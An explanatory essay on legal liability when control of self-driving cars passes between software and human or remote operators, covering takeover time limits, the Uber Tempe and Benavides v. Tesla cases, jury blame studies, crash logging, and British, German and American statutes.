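**The operator hands back an unsafe situation.** An operator steers a robotaxi out of an alley, stops it across a bicycle lane and returns control to the software. Three seconds later a cyclist runs into it. The software had control at the time, but the operator had put the car there. The operator's carelessness is still a legal cause of the crash, because a harm can have several legal causes and a cyclist in a bicycle lane is easy to foresee.

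Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a safer routine in which the operator guides the car back to a safe state and requests automated driving, the car confirms that automated driving is available, and the operator keeps monitoring until the two disconnect. A company that skipped these steps would have to explain why, although a court would treat the routine as evidence of what careful people do, not as a binding rule.

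Much of this trouble disappears if the car stops before anyone takes over, because nobody has to react within a second and the operator can look around first. A company needs a better reason to transfer control while the car is moving.

### Widen and Koopman's ten seconds

Leaving courts to decide these situations one at a time would be slow and produce inconsistent results. William Widen and Phil Koopman, who proposed the "computer driver", want state legislatures to set the rules in advance. Their proposal deals with a human occupant of the vehicle, so it needs some adapting for remote operators.

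*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) divides driving into four modes, which Koopman explained in the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*. In conventional mode, a person drives and is responsible as usual. In autonomous mode, no person has any driving duties, and the manufacturer is responsible. The manufacturer is also responsible in testing mode, because it has put potentially defective software on the road. Supervisory mode covers everything in between, where the software steers for a sustained period but the design relies on a person to help.

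In supervisory mode, responsibility moves according to these rules, which draw on Koopman's summaries in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* and in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023):

1. While the software is steering, it has the duty of care, and the manufacturer answers for any breach.
2. The software can return the duty to the person by requesting a takeover. The duty passes only after a safe harbor of ten seconds.
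3. The duty also returns to a person who ignores warnings from the car's driver-monitoring system, again after ten seconds.
4. The car must monitor the person effectively.
5. The person must intervene when it is reasonable to expect that they would know to do so.

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) specifies a safe harbor, a part of the takeover period in which the car's occupant cannot be contributorily negligent "as a matter of law". A judge would have to reject that argument without putting it to a jury. Contributory negligence usually means carelessness by the injured person, which reduces compensation in most American states and rules it out in a few, but Koopman and Widen also use the term for the occupant's part in a crash that hurts somebody else. After the safe harbor ends, an occupant who still hasn't responded can be negligent. An occupant who watches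 the car drive the wrong way down a one-way street and does nothing can also be negligent, even if the car never sends a takeover request.

The grace period exists because a car could otherwise request a takeover a tenth of a second before impact and leave the person liable. Monitoring matters because the manufacturer decides how much attention the system requires. If the manufacturer allows people to watch films, the car has to drive safely without help for as long as a viewer needs to get back to driving. If the design depends on the driver spotting a stopped fire truck with three seconds' notice, the car should be checking where the driver is looking.

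A fixed period of ten seconds is a compromise. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping uses the same figure, and it is long enough for most of the drivers in the takeover studies. But Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed period suits every driver and every road. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. That makes sense as engineering, but as a liability rule it would lead to a dispute over the prediction after every crash, which is the uncertainty Widen and Koopman want to avoid.

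In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Widen and Koopman themselves ask whether a reasonable driver might sometimes be unable to take over within ten seconds because the car has already put them in an unrecoverable position. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), a blog post by Koopman, suggests that re-engaging may take 10 seconds, 30 or sometimes longer. Ten seconds therefore works best as a minimum. It is also demanding for manufacturers, because a car at 25 mph travels 112 meters in that time and must either detect a hazard that far ahead or be able to slow down and drive safely on its own in the meantime.

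In remote assistance, the software steers the whole time, so the duty of care stays with the software and the manufacturer is liable even when an adviser's mistake made the car move. In remote driving, the duty would pass to the operator. If the manufacturer employs the operator, as Tesla does, the same company pays in either case. If a vendor employs the operator, the manufacturer can blame the vendor's employee once ten seconds have passed after a handover request. A legislature that extended the rules to remote operators would have to decide whether to allow this. It could keep the manufacturer liable alongside the vendor, so that the victim wouldn't have to prove what happened just before the ten seconds ran out.

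The rules are less satisfactory for the robotaxi in the bicycle lane. Under Koopman's wording, the software has the duty of care as soon as it is steering again. It gets no grace period of its own, though it may need a moment to determine where it is. This helps the cyclist, who can sue the manufacturer, but it could leave a careless operator's employer with too little liability unless the operator's negligence also counts.

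### The person nearest the crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases where a complex automated system fails and the human operator takes the blame. The operator protects the system by absorbing responsibility, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and much of the public blame fell on them.

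On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to step in if the software failed. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. It identified the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response to reduce false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez touched the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

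By any of the takeover figures, that alert left too little time to take over. Uber's safety case depended on Vasquez watching the road throughout. The police concluded that Vasquez had been streaming a television show, while Vasquez said the distraction was a phone that Uber required for work. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures, including its failure to guard against operators getting bored, as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

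Under criminal law, Vasquez could be held responsible alone. A civil court would probably have held Uber liable too, because Vasquez was working for the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no court decided how to divide the responsibility.

Vicarious liability therefore makes the moral crumple zone much weaker when the nearest human is the company's employee. Blaming the operator can still help the company in other ways, for instance by keeping its software out of the trial. The crumple zone works fully when the human is not acting for an employer or works for a different company. For example, if the owner of a 1X household robot takes control by phone a moment after the software has dropped a pan of hot oil onto the edge of the stove, the owner has no employer to pay the damages.

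### Whom people blame

American juries often decide how much fault each party bears, so their instincts matter. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to read short descriptions of a car that kills a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver share control, then rate blame and causal responsibility on scales up to 100. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

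When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, human or machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, the 786 participants in the first study blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. They also blamed the car and its maker less when a human filled one of the roles. The car and its maker scored 68 when machines filled both roles, 57 when a human was the backup and 53 when a human was the main driver. A second study, with 382 participants, found the same pattern.

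The machine had made the same mistake in each case, so people were more lenient toward it because a human was present. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In the largest of the five studies, with 2,000 participants, the human received less than 3 points more than the machine. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might fail to regulate these cars properly and that federal rules might be needed.

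Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people would excuse a driver who could not have taken over safely. They divided 250 participants among five versions of a story in which a car has driven itself for a long time, suddenly demands that the driver take over, and crashes when the driver fails to. The driver was paying attention, briefly distracted or distracted for longer. Some distracted drivers had chosen to do something else, such as look for a podcast, while others had let their minds wander without meaning to.

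Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower on awareness of the situation, and rated less aware drivers as less able to take control. This perceived lack of ability made no measurable difference to how much they blamed the driver. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, whether the drivers had chosen to listen to a podcast or had drifted into thinking about dinner. They blamed the car about 65 points less than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

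Both experiments are several years old and involve a person in the car, so they are weak evidence about a remote operator in 2026. Real juries have since considered similar facts. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami heard a case about a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. It assigned most of the fault (67%) to the driver, as the experiments would predict, and 33% to Tesla. Including punitive damages, Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million.

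These percentages can decide how much a victim collects. Arizona, where Waymo has a large fleet, has mostly abolished joint and several liability. If a jury there put 80% of the fault on an operator who worked only for an overseas vendor and 20% on the robotaxi company, the victim could collect only 20% of the loss from the company. If the court found under the lent-worker rule that the operator was also the company's servant, the company would owe the operator's 80% as well.

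### What the logs have to show

Nobody standing on the street can see a handover. Each way it can fail leaves different traces, and a claimant needs the right ones.

| What went wrong | What the records would need to show |
|---|---|
| Late or missing request | When the sensors detected the hazard and when the software sent the request |
| Late answer | When the request appeared on the operator's screen, when the operator opened it and what else the operator was handling |
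| Lost link | The delay and any lost data, measured at both ends, and when the car began its fallback |
| Unsafe hand-back | Where the car was, what was around it, who started the transfer and whether the software accepted it |

The company needs to keep what arrived on the operator's screen as well as the car's recording, because the operator may have seen an older or blurrier picture than the camera took. The clocks in the car and the control center must also agree. The UN lane-keeping regulation requires cars to record each activation, takeover request and override, but it allows the timestamps to be off by a second, which is longer than the interval between alert and impact in Tempe.

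Casey argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2020) that the detailed data logged by modern machines can indicate who was at fault, so courts can handle complicated accidents by inference and need not overturn existing law. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened.

In *A Liability-Based Regulatory Framework for Vehicle Automation Technology* (2023), Koopman objects that manufacturers have the logs and can easily learn what happened in a crash, including whether the automation was on, while victims struggle to get the data and interpret it. Where an ordinary driver could not reasonably be expected to keep the car safe, Koopman would presume the manufacturer liable unless it proves otherwise.

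Both arguments have merit, and the disagreement is mostly about access to the logs. In an American lawsuit the claimant can demand them. A company that expects a suit must preserve them, and if it deliberately destroys electronic records, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable. These rules are much more useful to someone with a broken spine and a lawyer willing to pay for experts than to someone with a broken wrist. Passengers, unlike pedestrians, may face a further obstacle if they accepted an arbitration clause in the company's app, because arbitration usually takes place in private.

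Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a company must report a qualifying crash if its automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software switched off at the last moment. In 2022 NHTSA reported that in 16 crashes of Teslas into stopped emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before impact. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman proposed a similar 30-second rule that would also require companies to collect the data actively. He urged Congress to make the reporting permanent and limit how much companies can redact.

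But the test of whether the system was "engaged" within the window determines which crashes must be reported and does not establish who was driving. A crash 25 seconds after an operator took over counts the same as one the software caused alone, so Tesla's reports could list the automated system as engaged when a person had steered the car into a fence. The window could also be too short for remote driving. At 10 mph a car covers about 134 meters in 30 seconds, so an operator who drove one down a long alley and hit someone at the far end might be outside the window. Whether the company had to report that crash would then depend on whether it treated the software as engaged while a person drove.

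## Do traffic laws settle who was driving?

Legislatures can spare an injured person much of the argument over who was in control by deciding in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. Britain and Germany have done so for compensation claims. Most American states that name a driver do so only for the traffic code, which helps an injured person much less. In all three countries, the result can change when a remote operator drives the car instead of advising it.

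### Britain: the insurer pays first

Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* to regulate cars that can drive themselves on British roads. The government will authorize each type of car, and every authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, this may be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership of the two. As 39 Essex Chambers explain in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must also specify how to switch the self-driving feature on and off. A court would therefore have an official description of when control passes.

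Some of these cars will need a person in the driver's seat for part of the trip. While the feature is on, the Act calls this person the user-in-charge, meaning someone in the car who can take control but is not controlling it. A user-in-charge commits no offence if the software drives badly. That protection ends if the car makes a transition demand and the time allowed runs out. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the road-safety charity PACTS, defines a transition demand as a timed demand to take control. The car must allow enough time, keep driving safely until the time is up, and cope safely if the person does nothing. Parliament did not fix a number of seconds, though Widen and Koopman would.

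A user-in-charge must be in the car, so an operator in a control center cannot be one. The software therefore cannot use a transition demand to pass legal responsibility to someone remote. For trips with no user-in-charge, Parliament provided for a licensed operator, a business that must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The PACTS glossary describes this business as overseeing the "non-driving elements" of the trip. Under that description, an employee who wrongly told a car that there was no school bus ahead would be doing non-driving work, even though the answer could decide whether the car drove on.

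Licensing rules and immunity from prosecution do not compensate injured people. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* describes the new parties as liable for accidents as well as offences, but an injured person would normally start with an older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The 2018 Act makes the car's insurer liable when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover its money from whoever was to blame, such as the manufacturer or the employer of a careless remote operator. The companies may still dispute who had control, but the victim doesn't have to wait for the result.

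This works well for remote assistance. A car that acts on an operator's advice is still driving itself, so the insurer pays whether the operator or the software made the mistake.

Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it and none needs to monitor it. Once a remote operator steers, the victim has to prove that the operator drove carelessly, as with any human driver, although fault would not have mattered while the car was driving itself. The same insurer may end up paying, because Britain requires motor insurance for human drivers too. Constant supervision creates the same burden of proof, because under the 2024 Act a car is not traveling autonomously if someone is watching it in order to intervene at once.

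Suppose the software steers toward a cyclist and an operator takes over half a second before the collision, too late to avoid it. Although a person had control at the moment of impact, the 2018 Act also covers accidents that an automated vehicle only partly caused, so the cyclist could argue that the software caused this one while it was still driving. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a late handover would deprive the cyclist of the insurer's guarantee.

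The Law Commission advised the government in 2023 that people hurt by remotely driven vehicles should receive compensation without having to prove fault. It also advised against letting people abroad drive cars remotely on British roads. Parliament put neither recommendation into the 2024 Act.

Most of the British scheme is not operating yet. The official legislation website labels Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* "prospective", meaning not in force. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. The insurer rule has been in force since 2021, but it covers only vehicles the government has recognized as able to drive themselves, and the government had recognized none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

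### Germany: the keeper pays, whoever is driving

In Germany the main defendant is the vehicle's keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense and for its own purposes. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must compensate anyone whom the vehicle injures while in operation, without proof of carelessness, unless force majeure caused the accident. This applies whether a person or a program was steering, and normally even if no driver could have stopped in time.

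Who was in control can affect how much victims can recover. The keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. Victims who need more have to prove fault. If a crash injures a busload of people, it might therefore matter a great deal to them whether the software or a remote person was driving.

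The driver is liable too under § 18 of the same Act, but can avoid liability by proving that the accident was not their fault. A driver who switches on an automated function legally remains the driver. Rules that the Bundestag passed in 2017 allow this driver to look away from the road, but require them to retake control without delay when the system asks, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer cope. The system must ask early enough to leave the driver sufficient time, but as in Britain, the legislation does not specify how many seconds.

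These cars must record the time and place whenever control passes between driver and system, and whenever the system asks the driver to take over. If somebody needs the data to make or defend a claim after an accident, the car's keeper must make sure they get it. The records are kept for six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. An American claimant would have to get the same information through a lawsuit.

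Germany has separate rules for vehicles that need no driver. They consist of an act that took effect in July 2021 and an ordinance from July 2022, according to the German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's draft ordinance *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024). Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, who provides what is in effect remote assistance. This person can switch the vehicle off and approve maneuvers for it but doesn't have to watch it all the time.

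German law requires the software veto that American companies describe. The vehicle must check any maneuver the supervisor specifies and stop safely instead if the maneuver would endanger someone.

The technical supervisor is not the driver, so the presumption of fault in § 18 doesn't apply, and a victim suing the supervisor would have to prove carelessness. Victims will seldom need to do so, because the keeper is liable anyway and must also buy insurance that covers the supervisor. The keeper's records are also closer to what a claimant needs in a case about bad advice, because they must include the times when the supervisor approved a maneuver, the commands and information that reached the vehicle from outside, and the delay on the connection.

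Remote driving became legal on ordinary German roads on December 1, 2025, under a further ordinance. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes it as a five-year trial. According to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, one of the first businesses to benefit was Vay, a Berlin car-sharing company whose remote drivers will deliver rental cars to customers' doors. Both the remote driver and the control equipment must be in Germany, so a company could not use an arrangement like Waymo's in the Philippines for remote driving.

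Under the ordinance, the remote person is the vehicle's driver while they are steering it or are required to steer it. The duty to steer matters most in a handover, because an operator who should have been steering but was looking at a phone is still the driver and has to disprove fault. If the video froze, the operator can probably disprove fault, but the vehicle's keeper still pays.

German law has an odd gap for slow vehicles. Vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h are exempt from the keeper's strict liability, but in 2021 the Bundestag removed this exemption for vehicles with an autonomous driving function, only while they are operating autonomously. If a sidewalk delivery robot that counts as such a vehicle ran somebody over while the software was driving, the keeper would be strictly liable. If a remote operator was steering it around a parked van at the time, the exemption would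 apply, and the victim would have to prove that someone was careless.

### American states: four answers to one question

American states regulate drivers and decide most questions of liability, and they disagree on who is driving a car that drives itself.

| State | Who is the driver or operator while the software drives | If a remote operator drives | If one only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | The automated driving system | The remote operator, who must be in the United States and have an American license | Still the system |
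| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system | Probably the remote operator | Still the system's owner |
| Georgia | The person who causes the car to travel with the system engaged | Probably the remote operator | The fleet company and, arguably, the adviser |
| California | The person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, whoever causes the technology to engage | The remote driver | Usually the fleet company |

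Florida's statute mentions remote operators. Elsewhere, whether a remote operator counts as the driver depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of "driver", which in most states is whoever has actual physical control of the vehicle. A person who steers remotely has that control.

Georgia's wording could cover people the industry calls advisers. If a car stops and prompts an operator for permission to proceed, an operator who answers "yes" has in a sense caused it to travel. A court might instead decide that the legislature meant the person or company that sent the car out. The argument for covering advisers is weaker in California, where the question is who engaged the technology, because the software of a car waiting for advice is normally already on.

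The Texas answer is clear for a robotaxi company that owns both its cars and its software, but less clear for a privately owned car whose buyer only licenses the software. The buyer might then own the car but not the driving system, which would make the manufacturer the operator. The statute also applies "solely" to compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, so it doesn't decide who pays for an injury.

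### A driver that nobody can sue

Tennessee went further and also treats the software as the driver when deciding whether a car's owner or lessee is liable for an injury. This applies while the system is fully engaged and the owner uses it reasonably and as the manufacturer instructs.

Suppose a statute treats a car's software as its driver, and the car runs over a pedestrian. If the pedestrian sues the owner for careless driving, the owner can answer that the software was driving. The pedestrian cannot sue the software, and a vicarious liability claim against the owner fails because the owner employed nobody who did anything wrong. That leaves a product liability claim against the manufacturer, which is more expensive to bring. The pedestrian is therefore worse off than if a person had been driving, even though the law identifies a driver.

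Other provisions can fill much of this gap. The same Tennessee statute preserves existing rights under product liability law and the common law, so the pedestrian can still argue that the owner skipped maintenance or that a remote operator gave a careless answer. Tennessee also requires $5 million of insurance for cars that operate without a human driver. But an insurer pays only if someone it covers is liable, so compulsory insurance doesn't help a victim who has no liable defendant.

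Michigan assigns liability more directly for some fleets. A manufacturer that runs an on-demand fleet under one of the state's statutes must assume liability for each incident in which the automated driving system is at fault, so the victim has a company to sue. A jury would still have to decide what counts as fault in a program, and could do so with Widen and Koopman's comparison with a careful human driver.

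In 2019 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, proposed that each driverless car have an "automated driving provider", a company that registers and acts as the car's legal driver under the traffic code. The provider resembles the British self-driving entity. The proposal has no effect in a state unless that state adopts it.

Even a statute limited to traffic rules can help a victim. In many states, breaking a safety law is evidence of carelessness or creates a presumption of it. If a Texas robotaxi runs a red light, the system's owner has broken the traffic code, and the victim's lawyer will try to use this in the injury case. The owner will respond that the statute makes it the operator "solely" for the purpose of traffic law. In a state where the law treats the software as the driver, it is harder to say whose violation it was.

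### What California requires of remote staff

California has the most detailed American rules on remote operators. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026. California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since driverless testing began there in 2018. The deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require manufacturers with cars in commercial service to follow the same rules on remote staff as manufacturers that are testing.

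The last public draft of those staffing rules, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), sets different requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver needs a permit, three years with a valid license, no more than one violation point and no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. The driver must not have been at fault in an accident that injured or killed someone. A remote assistant needs training, certification for each type of request and a valid driver's license. Both must be able to stop the car, and both may be employees, contractors or other people the manufacturer designates.

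Even if a vendor hires the operators, the manufacturer must train and certify them and remove any who no longer qualify. A claimant could cite these duties as proof that the manufacturer had the right to control the vendor's operators, which is the main question in the lent-worker cases. The manufacturer would reply that it was only obeying the law, and some American courts disregard control that a regulation imposes. The claimant could also rely on the rule about permit holders from *Eli v. Murphy*, which doesn't depend on who employed the operator.

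In the draft, a car is in autonomous mode when the automated system is driving and in conventional mode when a driver in the driver's seat has control, so a car steered from a control center is in neither. Police may send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance for a traffic violation in autonomous mode. The deployment rules also require a recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision in autonomous mode, and the manufacturer must keep the data for three years. Read literally, neither rule covers a crash that happens while a remote driver is steering. A sensible company would keep the data anyway, but a claimant could not use these rules to prove that it had to.

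The legislature has since added a statute, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, and which becomes operative on July 1, 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). It requires a remote driver to be in the United States and hold a license valid in California. The legislature declared in its findings that people "providing remote input" should also be in the country, because of the delay on long connections. But the binding rule covers only remote drivers, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines may continue working from there. An earlier version would have covered assistants too, and would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars, whereas Waymo has one on duty for about every 43.

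A claimant who proved that a remote driver was illegally working from abroad would still have to show that this helped cause the crash. If the car hit a parked van at 1 mph because the driver turned the wrong way, an extra tenth of a second of delay from the distance probably made no difference.

The staffing provision in SB 1246 may matter more in injury cases. A manufacturer must ensure that its remote staff can respond immediately to every call or incident where someone requests their support, unless a wider telecommunications failure outside its control has cut the connection. If a surge of requests left nobody free, the company could no longer defend itself simply by saying it had staffed for a normal day. Cities can also sue for civil penalties, including up to $10,000 for a car that obstructs an emergency response for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, but the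 money goes to the city rather than to anyone harmed by the delay.

### Bills in Congress

Federal law has traditionally governed how companies build vehicles and left driving and liability to the states. In February 2026 a House panel voted 12–11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, which, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026), would set federal rules for autonomous vehicles and limit the power of states and cities to regulate them. If those limits covered California's rules on remote staff, injured people would lose a standard to hold companies to. It would matter more to them whether the final law protected their lawsuits under state law. The existing federal vehicle safety statute protects those lawsuits, so a company that has met a federal safety standard can still be liable at common law.

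Other proposals are narrower. In May, House leaders released a transportation bill containing what would be the first comprehensive federal framework for driverless trucks (Cannon, 2026, *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill on how driverless cars should behave around emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

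In January, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced his AV Safety Data Act, which would make NHTSA require companies to report their mileage, unplanned stops and injuries. The mileage data would make it possible to calculate crash rates, but companies still would not have to disclose the number of remote takeovers.

When Markey published his report on remote operators on March 31, he said he would soon introduce a bill on remote assistance. According to his announcement (Capitol Releases, 2026), the bill would set standards for operators' locations, connection delay and operators' qualifications, and would require extensive reporting. He did not publish the bill's text with the announcement, and none of these provisions would decide who pays after a crash. But juries could compare a federal limit on delay with Waymo's 250 milliseconds from the Philippines. At present they have only the companies'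 word that such a delay is safe.

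## What does American product liability ask instead?

Most of the rules so far depend on who was in charge of the machine, or of the worker, at the time of the accident. A jury in an American product liability case instead decides whether the machine was defective when its maker released it. The fact that a person was steering may still affect what the jury decides about the cause of the harm and how it divides the blame. But the claimant does not have to identify someone who had authority over the careless act.

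A product liability claim can succeed where a negligence claim would fail. Suppose a remote operator sees a blurred picture, gives the answer most careful people would have given, and the car hits a cyclist. The operator was not careless, so the operator's employer is not vicariously liable. A product claim could still succeed if the manufacturer could reasonably have given the operator a clearer picture or designed the car to wait.

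### Three kinds of defect

State courts and legislatures make most American product liability law, and nearly all states recognize three kinds of defect. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out Florida's rules in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The claimant must prove that the product had a defect when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the injury.

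A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a camera mounted at the wrong angle on one robotaxi. The manufacturer is liable even if its quality control was excellent.

A design defect affects the whole product line, and Florida claimants can prove one in two ways. Under the consumer-expectation test, the product must have been less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Neither test requires the safest possible design. Lawyers call this strict liability, but Casey argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that the name is misleading for design claims because claimants must still show fault.

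The choice of test matters for a hybrid system. Jurors can tell without an engineer's help that a car should not drive past a stopped school bus, but ordinary people have no expectations about how long a car should wait for an operator's reply. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court reserved the consumer test for cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. In other cases, California follows *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

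A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that users would not otherwise recognize. Florida courts let an injured bystander sue over a missing warning to the user.

Bad driving by a trained program could be a manufacturing defect or a design defect. The claimants suing Tesla before Judge Bloom argued that software mistakes involving AI might count as manufacturing defects, which would have spared them from proposing a better design. She rejected the claim because they had no evidence that the software in the car differed from what Tesla intended. On that reasoning, a fault that every car in a fleet shares is a design defect, although a corrupted update on one car could still be a manufacturing defect.

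### Testing the design of a hybrid system

If the software asks for help too late, the claimant could propose a design in which the car slows down as soon as the software is unsure what it has detected. Uber's test car in Tempe kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg for several seconds without slowing. The manufacturer would reply that a car that brakes at every doubt will cause rear-end collisions and send its operators too many requests. Engineers can test that reply by replaying recorded trips with a more cautious setting and counting the extra stops. The company can do this cheaply because it already has the recordings, while the claimant has to obtain them in the lawsuit.

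A misleading prompt or poor video can be a design defect too. In Austin, Waymo's car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", which combines two questions. An agent who answers "No" may mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its lights are off. A safer tool might ask about the bus and the lights separately, offer a "can't tell" button, and keep the car stopped until a second agent agreed. These changes would add a few seconds of waiting and require some extra staff. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not establish why the agent answered incorrectly, so the wording may have played no part.

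A claimant can more easily argue that software is defective if it accepts unsafe advice, because the companies have told a senator that their software does not. If an operator proposes a path through a visible cyclist and the car follows it, the car has not behaved as its maker said it would. When the operator supplies an answer instead of a path, the claimant could propose software that keeps weighing what the car's cameras show. For example, a car that detects flashing red lights and an extended stop arm should not treat a single "No" from the operator as final.

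Some remote driving systems may have no speed limit, or one that is too high. Under Tesla's limit of 10 mph, an operator could still hit a barricade at 9 mph. A claimant could propose 2 mph, the speed of the tool Waymo built for moving a stopped car off a fast road. At 2 mph, the barricade collision would have involved about a twentieth of the energy, and the operator would have had more than four times as long to see the barricade. Driving 100 meters out of an alley would take almost two minutes, compared with 22 seconds at 10 mph. That delay seems acceptable in an alley, but a car moving that slowly on a busy road is a hazard, so a limit that varied with the location would be easier to defend.

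Because the seven companies' practices differ, a claimant's lawyer who needs a reasonable alternative design can often point to one that a competitor already uses. Motional's car stops before it asks for help, Tesla caps the speed of remote driving, and Nuro accepts only limited, structured input.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Judge Bloom's order came in the case that produced the most important American verdict so far on control shared between a person and driving software. The case involved no remote operator, but the main dispute was whether a predictable human mistake relieves the manufacturer of liability.

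On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

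The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert about them or apply the emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert. McGee admitted that the driver was responsible for stopping, but had also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the claimants said the car should have had features that blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside the lane.

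Tesla argued before trial that McGee was the only real cause of the crash. Judge Bloom disagreed, because an injury can have several causes and the claimants had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains that a strikeout disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. Tesla had recorded the misuse without doing much to restrict it. A jury could therefore treat the driver's inattention as a danger that a better design would have reduced.

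Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The judge considered these closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention the danger of ignoring them. Tesla's manual did mention the danger, but McGee had not read it. Not reading the manual would normally defeat a warning claim in Florida, but the claimants had evidence that the electronic manual was hard to use, so the judge left the question to the jury.

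The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Some early coverage, such as Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, gave the total as $329 million, which includes McGee's share.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The cut would leave a total of about $170 million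 if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The punitive award is already only about one and a half times the victims' whole loss.

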